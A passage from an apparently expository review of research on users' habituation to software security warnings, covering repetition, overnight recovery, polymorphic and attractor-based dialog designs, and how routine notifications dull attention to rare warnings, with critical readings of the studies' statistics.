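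Among students who always saw the same warning design, adherence fell from 87 percent at the start to 55 percent at the end, while it held up better in the group with changing warnings. By the third week, many students were installing apps that they had instructions to refuse, even though they still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey after the experiment, participants rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.03 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones.

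This result shows a link between repetition and behavior, which the scanner data could not show. The experiment recorded only the students' choices, though, so we can't tell whether they had stopped reading the warning. Some may have read it and decided that it didn't matter, since none of the apps did any harm.

### The fitted model

Vance and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the 2,695 warnings that listed a forbidden permission. Such a model predicts the odds of refusal, meaning the number of refusals for each installation, and works with their natural logarithm, the log-odds. For an unchanging warning with no preceding break, the equation is

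log-odds of refusal = 2.082 − 0.027n

where n is the number of warnings the student has already seen, harmless ones included. Each additional warning multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(−0.027), or 0.973, and so lowers them by 2.7 percent. To turn log-odds L into a probability, one calculates 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

| Warnings seen (n) | Time for an average student | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
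|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 2.08 | 89% |
| 24 | End of week 1 | 1.43 | 81% |
| 47 | End of week 2 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 71 | End of week 3 | 0.17 | 54% |

The first and last rows are close to the observed 87 and 55 percent. An exact match isn't expected, because each student has their own baseline in the model and the equation describes a student with a typical one.

A 2.7 percent decline in the odds of refusal is hardly noticeable from one warning to the next, and someone observing a student for a single day would probably miss it. Over three weeks, the decline takes students from about eight refusals per installation to little more than one.

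In the table, the probability of refusal falls by about 8 percentage points in the first week, 12 in the second and 15 in the third. The fall accelerates because of the form of the equation. In a logistic model with a single slope, every warning lowers the log-odds of refusal by the same amount, and when refusal is very likely, a given fall in the log-odds changes the probability only slightly. The model therefore can't show whether adherence was leveling off.

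The students also varied widely around the average in how reliably they kept refusing the forbidden permissions. In the model, the number of warnings, the design and the breaks together explain about 10 percent of the variation, and lasting differences between students explain another 25 percent.

### What a day's break added

In the same model, if at least a day had passed since the student last saw a warning, the log-odds of refusal were 0.787 higher, which more than doubles the odds. Since each warning lowers the log-odds by 0.027, the break offset the effect of about 29 warnings, or roughly six weekdays of warnings at the average rate. For a student who had already seen 47 warnings, the break would raise the probability of refusal from 69 to 83 percent.

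The estimated benefit of a break is large but imprecise. Its standard error is 0.414 (z = 1.90), so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 1.60, or from no benefit to the equivalent of 59 warnings. Vance and colleagues report the result as significant at the 5 percent level, which is true for a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.057, just above that level. A one-tailed test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted recovery in advance, but the result's significance depends on that choice.

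Higher adherence at the start of the next day could reflect renewed patience as well as recovered attention. Students saw the warnings without a preceding break later in the same day's task, when they might already have refused one app and be impatient to finish. The eye-tracking data help address this problem, because impatience could not change how many pictures a participant had to view in the scanner.

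The experiment ran only on weekdays, so participants had weekend breaks from the store's warnings. But the model has a single term for any break of a day or more, so a night and a weekend count the same. No one has tested whether people read a dialog more closely on Monday morning than on Tuesday morning. Vance and colleagues recommended in the 2017 paper that future research examine breaks of more than 24 hours.

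### Does attention recover less each time?

Vance and colleagues checked whether attention recovered less each night than the night before, which would be one sign of potentiation, the third property. They reasoned that each day strengthens the memory of the warning, so less of it fades before the next day.

The eye-tracking data suggest that recovery shrank with each night, though the evidence is convincing for only one of the two measures. The number of fixations that participants regained fell by an estimated 0.093 per night. Vance and colleagues call this significant, but their test statistic (chi-squared = 2.64) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, or just over 0.05 in a one-tailed test. The evidence is stronger for total fixation time, which they analyzed in an appendix. Participants regained 36 milliseconds on average, and this recovery shrank by 28 milliseconds per night (p ≈ 0.002).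 If the decline was steady, they regained about 77 milliseconds on the first night, 50 on the second, 22 on the third and nothing on the fourth.

Recovery also appeared to weaken over the days in the brain scans, but the results don't confirm it. Activity recovered significantly on days 2 to 4 in nearly every region examined, but not on day 5. A direct test for change across the days found no significant trend in any of the four regions (p-values from 0.10 to 0.91). This test is stronger evidence than the daily results, because a difference in significance between days can arise by chance. In the field experiment, each successive break increased adherence slightly less than the one before (by 0.008 on the log-odds scale), but this decline was also well within chance.

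Support for potentiation in dialogs is mixed at best. Even when recovery shrinks, potentiation may not be the cause. Average fixation time fell by 145 milliseconds from the first day to the second, but by only 32 from the fourth to the fifth. A response near its floor can fall only slightly during a session, so it has little to regain overnight, and this levelling off could explain the smaller recovery by itself. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the decline *within* a day gets steeper over the week. Vance and colleagues combined the days when they tested that decline, so their published tests cannot show whether it does.

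### How long the decline lasts

The evidence for long-term habituation is better. In the scanner, the daily averages were lower at the end of the week than at the start, despite a night's rest between days. In the field, adherence kept falling for three weeks although the students had every night and weekend off. At least part of the decline must therefore last until the next day and accumulate.

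Both experiments tested daily repetition, and neither measured how long the decline lasts after people stop seeing the warning altogether. To find out, the researchers would have had to invite the participants back after some weeks without it. A user who returns to a program after a month's vacation might pay attention to the first dialog again or dismiss it as quickly as before. Laboratory work on animals is consistent with a decline that lasts for weeks.

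During the breaks, participants still saw dialogs and notifications from other programs on their own computers and phones. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. If habituation spreads between similar dialogs, attention might recover more during a break with no dialogs at all.

The field experiment also bears on Wagner's idea that habituation lasts from one day to the next because people associate a stimulus with its surroundings. In the scanner experiment, participants returned to the same machine at the same hour, so they could have associated the warnings with the place. The students in the field experiment used their phones wherever and whenever they liked, and their adherence still declined, so a particular room can't have been necessary. This doesn't refute Wagner, because the app store's pages stayed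 the same and could have served as the context.

### How often the dialog appears

The fourth property concerns the spacing of repetitions, and none of these experiments varied it while keeping the number of showings equal. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues found in *Harder to Ignore?* that more habituation cut to a third the proportion of people who responded to a changed dialog, but they varied the amount of repetition rather than its spacing.

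A field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) comes closer to the frequency of warnings in everyday use. Kirwan and colleagues and the 2017 conference paper report that users in the study heeded warnings about the most common type of certificate error least often and responded to them fastest. This fits the idea that frequent warnings lose attention faster. But users may also have often found the common error harmless, which would give them good reason to ignore it.

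Comparing the two experiments by Vance and colleagues doesn't show how spacing affects habituation, even though warnings were much more frequent in the scanner than in the app store. The scanner experiment counted fixations on dozens of different warnings, while the app store experiment counted refusals of a single warning, so we can't tell in which one attention fell more with each showing. The researchers found the patterns of decline similar enough to call laboratory experiments useful proxies for real-world habituation, but because the measures differed, the comparison supports only a loose version of this claim.

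Their 2017 paper goes further and says that leaving time between warnings can effectively mitigate habituation. The study found that people regain some attention within 24 hours, but it did not compare shorter and longer intervals. Davis and Egger describe animal experiments in which long intervals led to a larger lasting decline than short ones, so spacing out a dialog might keep users attentive for longer but make their habituation harder to reverse.

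### Stronger warnings

A dialog can be intense because it is large, bright or moving, or because its message is alarming. The fifth property of habituation predicts that weak stimuli lose their effect faster, and designers often act on the same intuition when they make important warnings red.

Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in three brain regions, including the right anterior insula, fell with repetition to a similar degree for security warnings and ordinary software screenshots. The warnings produced more activity in these regions than the screenshots did, which is consistent with users having learned to associate such warnings with danger.

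Evidence from the visual areas conflicts. Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported in 2014 that habituation was more severe for warnings than for ordinary software images. In 2020, Kirwan and colleagues found that the response in these areas was stronger to ordinary screenshots than to warnings, and that it fell more steeply in some of them. The screenshots were on average about twice as wide and twice as high as the warnings. The researchers corrected for size statistically, and suggest that the screenshots also contained more to look at. A steeper fall from a higher start contradicts the fifth property as usually stated, but it is consistent with Wagner's SOP model, in which a strong stimulus loses more of its effect within a session than a weak one. The two experiments came from largely the same research group and used similar methods, so differences between laboratories probably don't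 explain the conflict.

The closest experiment on brightness and motion used colored discs instead of dialogs. In *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, Lewandowska, Dziśko and Jankowski (2022) displayed the discs near the edge of a screen while people concentrated on a task in the middle. They varied the discs' contrast, position and flash rate, and recorded how many participants noticed them. Medium contrast and two flashes per second were enough for the best visibility. Lewandowska and colleagues recommend high contrast only for brief, critical alerts, because longer use can irritate people and add to their mental load.

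This advice is useful for a status light or a notification in the corner. It applies less directly to a dialog that blocks the work, since a user can overlook a disc entirely but has to deal with the dialog. Users easily notice that such a dialog is there, but habituation may keep them from reading it. To test the fifth property properly, researchers would have to show the same text in a plain dialog and a striking one, repeat each equally often, and compare the decline in attention and the response to a common version afterwards.

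### Showings after the decline has stopped

The sixth property is that further showings after attention has stopped falling delay its recovery. This is the hardest property to test on dialogs, because an experimenter must first know when attention stops falling, and nobody has established that for warnings. In the experiment by Kirwan and colleagues, brain activity was still falling after six showings, and they leave the question of when further repetitions stop making a difference to future research. In the five-day experiment, fixations were still declining on the last day, after up to twenty showings of each warning.

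Averaging across people can also hide the floor, the level at which a person's attention stops falling. If some people stop reading a dialog after three showings and others after fifty, the group's average attention would decline smoothly even though each person's dropped abruptly. Researchers would have to find when each participant reaches the floor, keep showing the dialog to half of them, and then compare how much attention both halves regain after the same break. If the sixth property of habituation holds for dialogs, the half who saw the extra showings would take longer to start reading again, even though both halves had looked equally inattentive before the break.

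## Whether changing a dialog brings attention back

A night without seeing a dialog restores only part of users' lost attention to it. Changing the dialog may work faster because of stimulus specificity, the seventh property of habituation. If this property holds for dialogs, a large enough change in look or wording should restore some of the lost attention.

### Tones played to sleeping cats

The classic test comes from a doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Role of the Reticular Formation in Habituation* (Sharpless, 1954), whose journal version is *Habituation of the arousal reaction* (Jasper and Sharpless, 1956). Sharpless played sounds to sleeping cats and recorded the electrical activity of their cortex. In sleep the cortex produces large, slow waves. When a sound arouses the cat, small, fast waves replace them, and Sharpless's main measure of the response was how long the fast waves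 lasted.

Sharpless repeatedly played a tone of 500 cycles per second to one sleeping cat, for about three seconds each time. The first tone aroused it for 192 seconds and the tenth for only 7. After about thirty repetitions the tone had practically no effect. Sharpless then played a 100-cycle tone, and the cat woke immediately and stayed awake for over a minute. Later a 1,000-cycle tone woke it for more than half a minute. Between the two new tones, the cat still slept through the 500-cycle tone, so responding to a new tone had not revived its response to the old one.

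Sharpless reports that after habituation to a tone of 500 cycles, a smaller change, to 600 cycles, was "not very effective" in producing arousal. The tone became a new stimulus for the cat somewhere between a pitch 20 percent higher and a pitch twice as high, but the experiments don't locate the point more exactly. The question is harder for dialogs, because two tones of equal loudness differ mainly in pitch, whereas two dialogs can differ in wording, color, size, layout and movement, and nobody has a common scale for these.

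The new tones also lost their effect. Another cat heard the 500-cycle tone every quarter of an hour for about ten days. After two days of silence, the familiar tone aroused it for no more than 15 seconds, while a new 100-cycle tone aroused it for over 15 minutes. When Sharpless then played the two more or less in alternation, the new tone was clearly more effective for about eight trials, then permanently lost its advantage. In a cat without an auditory cortex, habituation eventually extended to all tones from 100 to 900 cycles, though a tone of 5,000 cycles still woke it. If a designer keeps varying a dialog within a narrow range, users might likewise get used to the whole range.

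Rearranging a familiar sound had a weak effect. After a cat had habituated to a sound that rose from 500 to 1,000 cycles, playing it as a fall from 1,000 to 500 produced at most a short spell of arousal, less than a sound in a new pitch range did. But slight irregular noises, such as a dropped pencil or the watchman's keys in the corridor, could wake a cat from deep sleep. Sharpless concluded that irregularity and change mattered more than loudness. This is relevant to designers who make a dialog bigger and redder when people stop reading it.

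### New text in a familiar frame

Most software changes only a dialog's text. In the third experiment of *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice such a change. They paid online workers to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. The dialog's status field showed a running count of the copies answered, in two alternating wordings, and only the "yes" button worked. After 150 seconds, the "no" button also became active, and the field now displayed an instruction to press it to finish the study early.

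Only 14 percent of those who saw a plain dialog pressed "no" the first time the new message appeared, even though reading it would have let them receive full pay for less work. Another group got the new message after just 22 showings, far fewer than most people reached in 150 seconds, and 13 percent of them responded at once. At this very fast pace, attention to the field seems to have reached about its lowest level within 22 showings.

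The 14 percent figure alone doesn't show a decline, because the participants might have been careless readers from the start. In the 2014 follow-up, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledged this gap and varied the number of showings before the change. The four levels were 1, 3 or 20 showings, or as many as a person could answer in 150 seconds (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019, *Replication*). Without any aid to attention, the share of people who responded to the new message fell to a third as repetition increased. Carelessness alone can't explain that drop, since it would have affected all four groups equally.

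So most people did not respond to a new sentence in the old frame as a new stimulus. This may be because the text in the field had been changing throughout the 2013 experiment, and none of the earlier changes had mattered. People could learn to ignore the field along with its changes, much as the cat without an auditory cortex came to sleep through a whole range of tones. More people might have noticed the new sentence if the field had stayed the same until it appeared.

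The task was artificial, and the instructions encouraged speed. But the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues points to the same conclusion under more natural conditions. Adherence to the warning with an unchanging design fell there too, even though its text varied and sometimes mattered a great deal.

### Shuffled answers and delayed buttons

If new text isn't enough, designers can change the dialog around it. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) proposed dialogs that keep changing the form of the answer they require and delay when a user can give it. Later researchers used "polymorphic warning" more broadly to mean any warning whose appearance changes each time it is shown.

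*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes an experiment with these dialogs. Participants played an office employee with ten unread emails, each with a Word attachment. Two attachments were necessary for the job and eight were suspicious. In the first round, the email program used its ordinary dialogs, which gave no warning. In the second, with a different set of emails, a dialog asked why the user wanted to open the attachment, listed the possible answers in a new random order each time, and kept the final "open" option inactive for a few seconds.

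The 13 participants opened 79 percent of the suspicious attachments with the ordinary dialogs and 52 percent with the new ones. They still opened 96 percent of the attachments they needed, down from 100 percent, so the new dialogs didn't just make them more cautious about all attachments. Their tasks didn't take significantly longer with the new dialogs.

The experiment provides little evidence about habituation, however. The new dialogs added a warning, advice, shuffled answers and a delay, and any of these could have produced the result. The warning and advice would work even on someone who had never seen a dialog before. Villamarín Salomón also excluded 5 of the 18 recruits because they had opened fewer than half of the suspicious attachments in the first round. People chosen for a poor first score tend to do better the second time whatever the dialog, so the drop from 79 to 52 percent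 probably overstates the benefit. In their review, Vance and colleagues class the 2007 study among those that only inferred habituation.

### A new look at each showing

Vance and colleagues isolated the effect of changing a warning's appearance much better. An earlier brain-imaging study by members of the same group tested twelve ways of varying a warning, and four held attention best: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it grow. In the five-day scanner experiment, each changing warning appeared once a day in each of these four versions.

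Within a day, fixations fell by 0.31 per showing for the unchanging warnings and by 0.20 for the changing ones. Over the whole week the difference was smaller, with fixations falling by 0.115 per showing for the unchanging warnings and 0.091 for the changing ones. Activity in eight brain regions also fell less steeply with repetition for the changing warnings, though in one region the difference was not quite significant.

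The weekly figures give a rough estimate of how new each version was to the participants. Each version appeared a quarter as often as an unchanging warning. If people had responded to the versions as unrelated stimuli, fixations should have fallen about a quarter as fast, by 0.029 per showing. If the changes had made no difference, fixations should have fallen by 0.115. They actually fell by 0.091, which is much closer to 0.115, so most of the habituation to one version carried over to the others. This estimate assumes a steady decline and ignores the longer gaps between showings of the same version, but any similar estimate would still suggest that a jiggle or a red background made a familiar warning slightly new at best.

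The effect on behavior was larger. In the app store, the changing permission warning had 16 versions, half of them animated. Each student assigned to it saw four versions in random order for four days, then four new ones. Adherence in this group fell from 87 to 76 percent in three weeks, while adherence under the unchanging warning fell to 55 percent.

In the fitted model, each additional warning lowered the log-odds of refusal by 0.012 in the changing group and 0.027 in the unchanging group, so it took more than two changing warnings to lower them as much as one unchanging warning. The size of this benefit is uncertain. Given its standard error, the changing look could have removed anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of the decline.

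Changing the warning did not stop the decline. If the slope of 0.012 had continued, the typical student in the changing group would have dropped to 55 percent after about 175 warnings, or between seven and eight weeks at the average rate. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Students could have levelled off before then, or habituated faster once there were no new versions left to show.

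Vance and colleagues had also predicted that attention would recover better overnight if the warning kept changing, because people would form a weaker memory of it and forget it sooner. Neither experiment supported this. In the eye-tracking data, recovery was smaller for the changing warnings by 0.17 fixations, a difference that could be due to chance. A simple explanation is that attention to those warnings had fallen less during the day, so there was less to regain. The published estimates imply that participants regained about half of the fixations they had lost between a warning's first and fourth showing, whether it was unchanging (about 0.45 of 0.93) or changing (about 0.29 of 0.60). The app-store data are too imprecise to show even a large difference in recovery.

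The strength of the stimulus, rather than novelty, could also explain the slower decline in refusals. Half of the versions moved, and by the fifth property of habituation, a stronger stimulus should lose its effect more slowly even if it never changes. The two groups began at about the same level, so the versions had no obvious advantage at first sight. But to separate the effects of change and strength, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the same animated version every time. Movement may also lose its effect with repetition. Turatto argues in *Habituation (of attentional capture) is not what you think it is* that habituation could explain why sudden appearances on a screen capture less attention when repeated.

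Going back to the old design seems to lose the benefit of the change. According to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, Kim and Wogalter found in 2009 that a new warning design made people more alert, but that habituation returned when the familiar design did. Similarly, the cat woke to a new tone but slept through the next 500-cycle one. A redesign therefore has to stay in place, though it too will become familiar.

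Constantly changing warnings also makes fake ones harder to spot, because users can't recognize a forgery by its odd appearance if the real warnings never look the same twice. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's blog post *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) made a related objection, that defeating habituation conflicts with making genuine warnings recognizable and hard to imitate. However, many users already miss forgeries. In a study by Sharek and colleagues that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues summarize, most participants clicked "OK" on real and fake warnings alike. Varying warnings would therefore take away a safeguard, but one that few people use.

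### Drawing the eye to the words that matter

Redesigning the whole dialog may draw attention to the wrong part of it. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared several attractors, which are dialog elements that direct attention to the key text. The simplest was passive and used yellow letters on a black background, following an American standard for hazard labels. The others kept the risky option inactive until some time had passed or the user had done something. These took effect only when the user moved the mouse to that option, so users could still cancel immediately.

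- **Delay:** a yellow highlight travels from the risky option to the key text, and the option stays inactive for five seconds.
- **Reveal:** the key text disappears and comes back letter by letter.
- **Swipe:** the user has to move the mouse across the key text from left to right.
- **Type:** the user has to retype the key text and cannot paste it.

In the first experiment, people testing online games saw what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software. The listed publisher was either "Microsoft" or the misspelled "Miicr0s0ft". The 2,277 people who reached the dialog each saw it only once, so they had no chance to habituate to the attractors. The experiment with the status field, by contrast, tested attractors on people who had just seen them repeatedly.

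| Attractor | Installed software from "Microsoft" | Installed software from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the new message at once after many showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Highlight and delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Highlight and reveal | 64% | 34% | 56% |
| Highlight and swipe | 67% | 32% | 43% |
| Swipe alone | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Type | 60% | 32% | 73% |

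The first time people saw it, colored text worked almost as well as the attractors that made them wait or act. It reduced installations from the false publisher by more than a third and left installations from the real one unchanged. After people had seen it many times, it was practically useless. The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but within the last column, every attractor that made people wait or act did far better than color.

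The figure for the highlight combined with swiping was probably low because the text was hard to read. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suspect that the yellow highlight and a green arrow behind the text caused the problem.

### The cost in time and in useful work

The median time for a first swipe was 37 seconds, most of which people spent working out what the dialog required them to do. With practice this fell to under five seconds, including three or four for the swipe itself. A person who answered a hundred such dialogs a day would spend five to seven minutes on them. Typing was the slowest of all. Busse and colleagues note that people in the 2014 experiment got faster at swiping but not at typing, which is why they used the swipe in their own replication.

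Attractors can also deter people from things they ought to do. In their second experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had a game ask for extra permissions. In the harmless version, which asked to store a website cookie, 57 percent of people who saw a plain dialog agreed, compared with only 23 percent of those who had to retype the request. The groups were small (30 people had to type), but the size of the drop suggests that many gave up rather than type. With a ten-second delay instead of a five-second one, fewer people granted access to all their files (19 percent instead of 27), but fewer also accepted the harmless cookie (24 percent instead of 36). The extra five seconds seem to have discouraged people without helping them tell the two requests apart.

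In their main statistical test, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues checked whether an attractor lowered acceptance of dangerous requests more than it lowered acceptance of safe ones.

### Novelty or forced reading

Swiping and typing might have worked only because they were new to the participants, in which case their effect would fade with repetition, like that of the yellow text. If they worked because nobody can complete them without looking at the words, repetition should weaken the effect very little.

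A less successful attractor from the first experiment helps to distinguish the two explanations. It was a small pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name and had an "OK" button. It was as unfamiliar as the other attractors and also required an action, but people could click "OK" without looking at the name. Of those who saw it, 55 percent installed the software from "Miicr0s0ft", not much below the 61 percent with a plain dialog, so an unfamiliar interruption was evidently not enough by itself.

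Novelty also doesn't explain the results of Villamarín Salomón's experiment with email attachments well. A novelty effect should be greatest the first time a dialog appears, but the new dialogs showed an advantage only after participants had accepted about three suspicious attachments with them. Villamarín Salomón attributes this to participants discovering how much effort accepting an attachment now took. If so, the shuffled answers worked more by making acceptance harder than by surprising participants.

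The best evidence is the 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, because it varied repetition directly. Some attractors became less effective the more often they were shown, as the plain dialog did. Two others forced people to interact with the changing text, and the share who noticed the new message did not fall for either. Busse and colleagues identify these two as swiping and typing. A novelty effect should have faded over 150 seconds of constant repetition, so forced reading better explains both results.

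The case is stronger for typing than for swiping. The status field spelled out a new number at each repetition, so people who had to type it couldn't do so from memory. If a dialog always asks for the same word, such as "delete", users can type it out of habit without reading anything else. Swiping requires even less attention. Users have to move the mouse across the text, and their eyes usually follow it, but with enough practice they might make the movement while looking at the button. The experiments lasted minutes, and nobody has tested whether swiping still works after months. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also say that annoyance may have inflated their 2013 results, since people tired of swiping or typing had more reason to try the "no" button once it became active.

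Reading the text doesn't guarantee the right choice either. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft", 31 installed the software, and 23 of those 31 later picked the false name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. In the experiment with the status field, about a quarter of the typing group missed their first chance to stop, even though they must have copied out an instruction to press "no" before pressing "yes".

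## How habituation to routine notifications spreads to rare warnings

Habituation to one dialog can generalize to others that look like it. This helps explain why a redesigned dialog, which still resembles the old one, regains only part of users' attention. Unrelated dialogs can look just as similar. Someone who has clicked away a hundred "Update complete" boxes may hardly look at a malware warning they have never seen before if it appears in the same kind of box. Generalization matters most for rare warnings, because users see them too seldom to habituate to them directly.

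Visual consistency is a basic principle of interface design, and Apple and Microsoft give developers guidelines and ready-made components that make dialogs look alike. This helps users, because someone who has learned to operate one dialog can operate the next. But it also means that people may already be deeply habituated to a warning they have never seen, as Vance and colleagues argued in 2019 in the first of two papers called *The Fog of Warnings*.

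### How similarity could spread the decline

One explanation is that similar stimuli have parts in common. Poon and Young describe habituation as transferring to other stimuli that share habituating elements with the original. The worked example of Wagner's SOP model shows what this could mean in numbers. In that example, a stimulus that returned after 32 moments produced a peak response of 0.41 instead of 0.80. Suppose that a different stimulus arrives at that moment instead, and that a fraction s of its elements also belong to the old one. Its peak would be roughly

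peak = 0.41s + 0.80(1 − s)

If the two stimuli share three quarters of their elements, the new one gets a response of 0.51, hardly more than the old one would get. If they share a quarter, the response to the new one is 0.70.

Gershman's filtering model explains the spread of habituation by distance instead of shared parts. *Habituation as optimal filtering* treats stimuli as points in a space and assumes that the statistical link between two stimuli weakens exponentially with the distance between them. The more a new stimulus differs from the habituated one, therefore, the stronger the response to it. The paper acknowledges that this result is essentially built into the assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence for the model.

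In both accounts, generalization is a matter of degree. This fits the result that the sleeping cats ignored a slightly higher tone but woke to a much higher one. Neither account provides the missing scale for measuring how similar two dialogs are.

### A message about lost data

In an early experiment on this question, described in *Signal Words and Signal Icons in Application Control*, the accounting researchers Amer and Maris (2006) had 88 business students enter sales orders for an imaginary sporting goods wholesaler. After each of the first eight orders, the students saw a box with the word "Warning", an exclamation mark and a question about whether they wanted to edit the data. They usually answered "No". As mentioned earlier, viewing time fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings.

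After the ninth order, the network connection appeared to fail. A box in the same style then told the students that they would lose all their data unless they pressed "Yes" to save it to a local file. The researchers varied the word and the icon in this message. They also recruited a control group of 33 students, who entered the same nine orders without seeing any edit requests.

| Earlier edit requests | Word and icon in the data-loss message | Saved their data |
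|---|---|---|
| Eight | "Warning", exclamation mark (unchanged) | 11% |
| Eight | "Notice", letter i | 20% |
| Eight | "Critical", cross | 39% |
| None | "Warning", exclamation mark | 97% |

The control group saw the same message as the first group and had typed just as much, so neither an unclear message nor tiredness can explain the gap between 97 and 11 percent. The researchers recruited the control group later rather than assigning students at random, but two groups of similar students probably wouldn't differ this much for other reasons.

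Most of the habituated students must have repeated the answer they had practiced eight times, which was now the wrong one. If they had stopped reading and pressed a button at random, far more than 11 percent would have pressed "Yes". If the practiced answer had been "Yes", equally inattentive students would have scored close to 100 percent. A habit of answering therefore spread to the similar dialog along with the inattention, and the experiment can't separate the two.

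Amer and Maris concluded that changing the word and icon helps only if the new ones are more alarming. In a separate experiment, 316 students had rated the severity of such combinations on a ten-point scale, with averages of 2.64 for "Notice" with the letter i, 5.41 for "Warning" with the exclamation mark and 7.38 for "Critical" with the cross. The published percentages and p-value for saving data fit counts of 3 out of 27 students with the unchanged look, 6 out of 30 with "Notice" and 12 out of 31 with "Critical". By these counts, "Critical" did better than the unchanged look (p ≈ 0.02), but its lead over "Notice" could be chance (p ≈ 0.11). The groups were too small to show whether a more alarming look works better than one that is merely different. Even with "Critical", about six in ten students lost their work.

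### Consent dialogs that resemble license agreements

In a much larger study outside the laboratory, *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a license agreement, the text people must accept before installing a program, the more users accepted it blindly. To distinguish careful answers from automatic ones, the researchers recorded how long users took and whether they opened the online help.

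Böhme and Köpsell suspected that years of license agreements had trained people to accept, and that this response "seems to spill over" to decisions about online safety and privacy. They assumed this training and did not vary it, so their results show that resemblance to a license agreement affects consent but do not show why. Users may instead have reasoned that such a dialog is a formality they have to accept to continue, which is usually true of license agreements.

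Judgments and choices can also carry over without any loss of attention. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Sunshine and colleagues in which users correctly judged the risk behind a certificate warning on a library's website, then wrongly assumed the risk was the same on a bank's. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of six cookie banner designs on 3,947 people in France. The design people saw first still influenced their choices shortly afterward, when the banners were neutral. Someone who reads every banner carefully could show this effect too.

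In a 2008 study by Egelman and colleagues, some participants ignored a phishing warning because they mistook it for one they had seen before. This is closer to generalization, but the observation was incidental. Vance and colleagues point out that the carry-over in the studies by Egelman, Sunshine, and Amer and Maris was always between messages of the same type. None of these studies tested whether ordinary notifications make people less attentive to security warnings.

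### One warning after fourteen notifications

Vance and colleagues tested this in a 2019 experiment with 600 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants used their own computers to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. They had ten seconds for each picture, and an on-screen bar showed their bonus shrinking by five cents with every mistake. The pictures seemed to be on live websites that the researchers did not control, and participants had to accept the risk of visiting them. The websites were really screenshots, but this setup made a security warning plausible. Participants later rated the warnings well above 5 out of 10 for realism.

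After each picture, a small box styled like Firefox's location request showed participants how well they were doing, and they had to click "continue" to proceed. Eventually a different message replaced this box, and the task then ended. Half of the participants saw this message after the first picture, before any score boxes. The other half saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

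Four of the five possible messages had security implications. A website's request for the user's location looked most like the score box, and a request to install a browser add-on was the next most similar. The prompts to save a program file and to open a spreadsheet with macros, small programs that can carry malware, looked quite different. The fifth message was a picture of a yellow duck. About 60 people saw each message at each of the two points.

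The researchers reported how often people clicked through a warning (took the riskier option) as odds and odds ratios. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the rate. For the location request, the odds were 0.33 when it came first, which gives 0.33/1.33, or 25 percent. After 14 score boxes, the odds were 2.60 times as high, or 0.86, which gives 46 percent. The table shows the rates for all four warnings and the changes in response time and cursor speed implied by the fitted models.

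| Message | Clicked through when first | Clicked through after 14 score boxes | Change in response time | Change in cursor speed (pixels per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request (most similar) | 25% | 46% | −1.1 s | +0.10 |
| Add-on request (similar) | 25% | 39% | −0.7 s | +0.11 |
| Save a program file (dissimilar) | 3% | 3% | −0.5 s | +0.32 |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros (dissimilar) | 13% | 8% | +0.1 s | +0.18 |
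| Duck | – | – | −0.2 s | −0.10 |

Seeing fourteen harmless score boxes in a few minutes raised acceptance of the location request by about 21 percentage points. People who saw a warning late reported about as much concern about it as those who saw it first, so the boxes seem to have changed what people did without changing how dangerous they thought the warning was.

### How firm the similarity effect is

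The rise for the location request is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.20 to 5.62, so with the starting rate held at 25 percent, the later rate could be from 28 to 65 percent. The evidence for the add-on request is weaker. Its interval runs from 0.89 to 4.24, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The published p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

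The two dissimilar warnings showed no significant rise, but habituation may still have affected them. So few people agreed to save the program file that the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 7.34, which is compatible with a rise from 3 to 18 percent. Showing that similarity matters requires comparing the rises directly. A rough pooling of the published estimates gives an odds ratio of about 2.2 for the two similar warnings and 0.7 for the two dissimilar ones. The difference is just significant (p ≈ 0.04), so it supports the similarity effect only modestly.

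The warnings also differed in content, not just appearance. Sharing one's location with a website is a familiar request that many people grant, while an unexpected program file is alarming in any design. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the file message may have seemed out of place in a task about pictures, which could have made people more dismissive of it. Inattention can even lower the click-through rate if canceling is the quickest way to dismiss a message. A clean test would need to show the same request in two designs, one like the score box and one unlike it.

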